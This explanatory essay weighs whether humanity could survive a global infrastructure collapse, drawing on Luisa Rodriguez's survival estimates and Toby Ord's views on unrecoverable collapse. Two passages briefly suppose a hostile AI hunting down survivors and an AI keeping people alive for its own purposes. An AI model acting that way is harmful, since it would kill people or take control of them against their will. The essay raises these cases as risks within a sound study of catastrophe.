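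Villages without electricity still depend on medicines from factories. More than 30 million people take HIV drugs, most of them in Africa, and many would die within a few years without them. Malaria kills about 600,000 people a year even with modern drugs and treated bed nets. Measles killed an estimated 2.6 million a year before vaccination became widespread. It would return as unvaccinated children were born, though it tends to die out in small communities with few visitors.

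Aid would also stop. The World Food Programme feeds roughly 100 million people in a typical recent year, many of them in countries where few homes have electricity. Without food shipments, a drought could kill as many people as droughts did in the 19th century.

### Herders, isolated peoples and islands

Herders can move their animals away from danger, and goats and camels live on plants that people can't eat. But many herding families get much of their calories from grain, and they sell animals to buy it. If the grain markets closed, they would have to slaughter more of their herds, and dry land supports few people on milk and meat alone. Some herds also drink from boreholes with diesel pumps.

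Isolated peoples could much more clearly live without the grid or industry. Perhaps 100 to 200 groups, mostly in the Amazon, avoid contact with the outside world. The people of North Sentinel Island in the Indian Ocean, who may number 50 to 200, have no power, piped water or imported food to lose. A collapse would harm such groups only if it brought refugees or disease to them. They are few, but because they don't depend on outside supplies, cutting off those supplies cannot by itself kill everyone.

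Much larger populations might survive on islands that export food. Australia usually harvests more than a tonne of wheat per resident, about four times what a person needs. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord finds it "hard to see why" New Zealand wouldn't keep most of its technology and institutions in a nuclear winter. *Why I'm less optimistic than Toby Ord about New Zealand*, which quotes him, objects that the country could still collapse if trade stopped, huge numbers of refugees tried to enter or the shock disrupted its politics.

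*Islands, nuclear winter, and trade disruption as a human existential risk factor* finds that some islands could probably feed their people through a nuclear winter, but could lose their industry if trade stopped. New Zealand, for example, imports all its refined fuel. According to the country's Public Health Communication Centre (PHCC), one study of how New Zealand would cope with a nuclear war consulted 300 industry experts, and no study in the 35 years since had been as thorough.

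In an infrastructure collapse, crops would still get normal sunlight, which improves the islands' chances. But being surrounded by sea does not protect against cyberattacks, and a worldwide one could take down New Zealand's grid too. The islands would then be useful mainly for their plentiful food and few unwanted arrivals, and less for keeping modern industry running.

### The smallest population that could recover

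A surviving group needs enough people to avoid severe inbreeding. Rodriguez puts the minimum at 100 to 1,000, with a reasonable balance of men and women. According to a summary of her interview with Wiblin and Harris (2021), in *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all*, as few as 300 might be enough.

She points out that a smaller group would not necessarily die out, though inherited diseases would become more common. She gives the example of today's 10 million Ashkenazi Jews, who descend from about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago. This is good evidence about genetics, but it is only weak evidence that a small group could survive on its own, because those 350 people lived among much larger populations and could trade with them.

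Some conservation biologists would want a population to have at least 500 breeding adults for long-term health, which might mean 1,500 people counting children and the old. Even a minimum of 10,000 would be far below the number likely to survive a collapse.

### Why 99% mortality is not extinction

If 99% of the world's 8.2 billion people died, about 80 million would still be alive, close to the population of Germany. The table lists several levels of mortality and Rodriguez's judgement of whether each would lead to extinction within about a generation.

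| Share who die | Survivors | Rodriguez's view of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.1 billion | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | 820 million | Very unlikely |
| 99% | 82 million | No separate rating |
| 99.99% | 820,000 | Fairly unlikely |
| 99.999% to 99.9999% | 82,000 to 8,200 | Passes 50% somewhere in this range |

She calls extinction "fairly likely" at 99.99% mortality in one sentence of her post but "fairly unlikely" in her summary and conclusion, so "fairly likely" seems to be a slip. Her cases of 90% and 99.99% mortality also include severe climate cooling, which an infrastructure collapse would not cause.

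Rodriguez expects existing stocks to support billions of people for only several months to a year, followed by violent competition until the survivors have enough to live on. She thinks between 1 and 2 billion people are subsistence farmers, who grow food mainly for their own households. Even if half of humanity died and only 10% of the remaining farmers could carry on, more than 50 million would be left. She adds that 3.7 million Americans call themselves "preppers", and that if 1% of them were truly prepared, those 37,000 would far exceed the minimum.

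She also considers the world's roughly 440 civilian nuclear reactors, some of which need backup generators to keep cooling water moving. In a long blackout, some could melt down. Meltdowns would add to the deaths, but the contamination would not reach everyone. The Chernobyl accident contaminated under 60,000 square miles, only a small part of it badly enough to kill people. Australia covers nearly 3 million square miles and has just one reactor.

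#### The odds for scattered groups

Rodriguez's main calculation treats survivors as separate groups. If each of *n* groups has a probability *p* of dying out, and their fates are independent, the probability that all of them die out is *pⁿ*. If 800,000 people live in 800 groups of 1,000, and each group has a 99% chance of dying out, the probability of extinction is 0.99⁸⁰⁰, or about 1 in 3,000. With 80 groups of 10,000, it rises to 45%, though Rodriguez thinks 99% is far too pessimistic for groups that large. If each of those 80 groups had a 90% chance of dying out, the probability of extinction would be about 1 in 5,000.

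The weak point, as she acknowledges, is the assumption that each group's survival is independent of the others'. If there were a 1% chance of something killing every group at once, the probability of extinction would be at least 1% however many groups there were, and the 1 in 3,000 figure would be irrelevant. Droughts and local epidemics are unlikely to kill every group if they are scattered across several continents, as RAND's team also reasoned. A hostile AI that searched for survivors could kill them all, but that would involve more than cutting off their supplies.

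She also reports spending only five to ten hours on whether people could live without critical systems and one to two on conflict after a 50% loss, and she calls the work a first step. The exact probabilities deserve little weight, but the conclusion about lost supplies alone doesn't depend on them, because hundreds of millions of people already grow much of their own food.

#### Survival without recovery

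People might survive a collapse and still never rebuild. *The precipice* (2020), Ord's book on threats to humanity's future, defines an existential catastrophe as a permanent loss of humanity's potential, and treats extinction and unrecoverable collapse as separate kinds. Ord told Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, that there was a 10% chance of losing that potential to AI this century. He said he was not claiming that AI would kill everyone, although people sometimes quote the figure as his estimate of extinction. AI might keep people alive for its own purposes.

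Ord doubts that most disasters could end civilization everywhere. The Black Death killed about a third of Europeans without causing even a regional collapse, and civilization has arisen independently more than five times. Humans have survived for about 2,000 centuries, nearly all of them without farming, so the natural risk of extinction is probably below 1 in 2,000 per century. This is strong evidence that people can live without industry, although survivors of a collapse would have to cope with damaged land and the loss of many skills.

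The evidence about rebuilding industry is much weaker. As Wiblin and colleagues discussed with Ord, there has been only one industrial revolution, and earlier generations would have already burned much of the easily reached coal and oil. Ord said some people put the chance of recovery at 99.9% and others at 10%, with very little information to decide between them.
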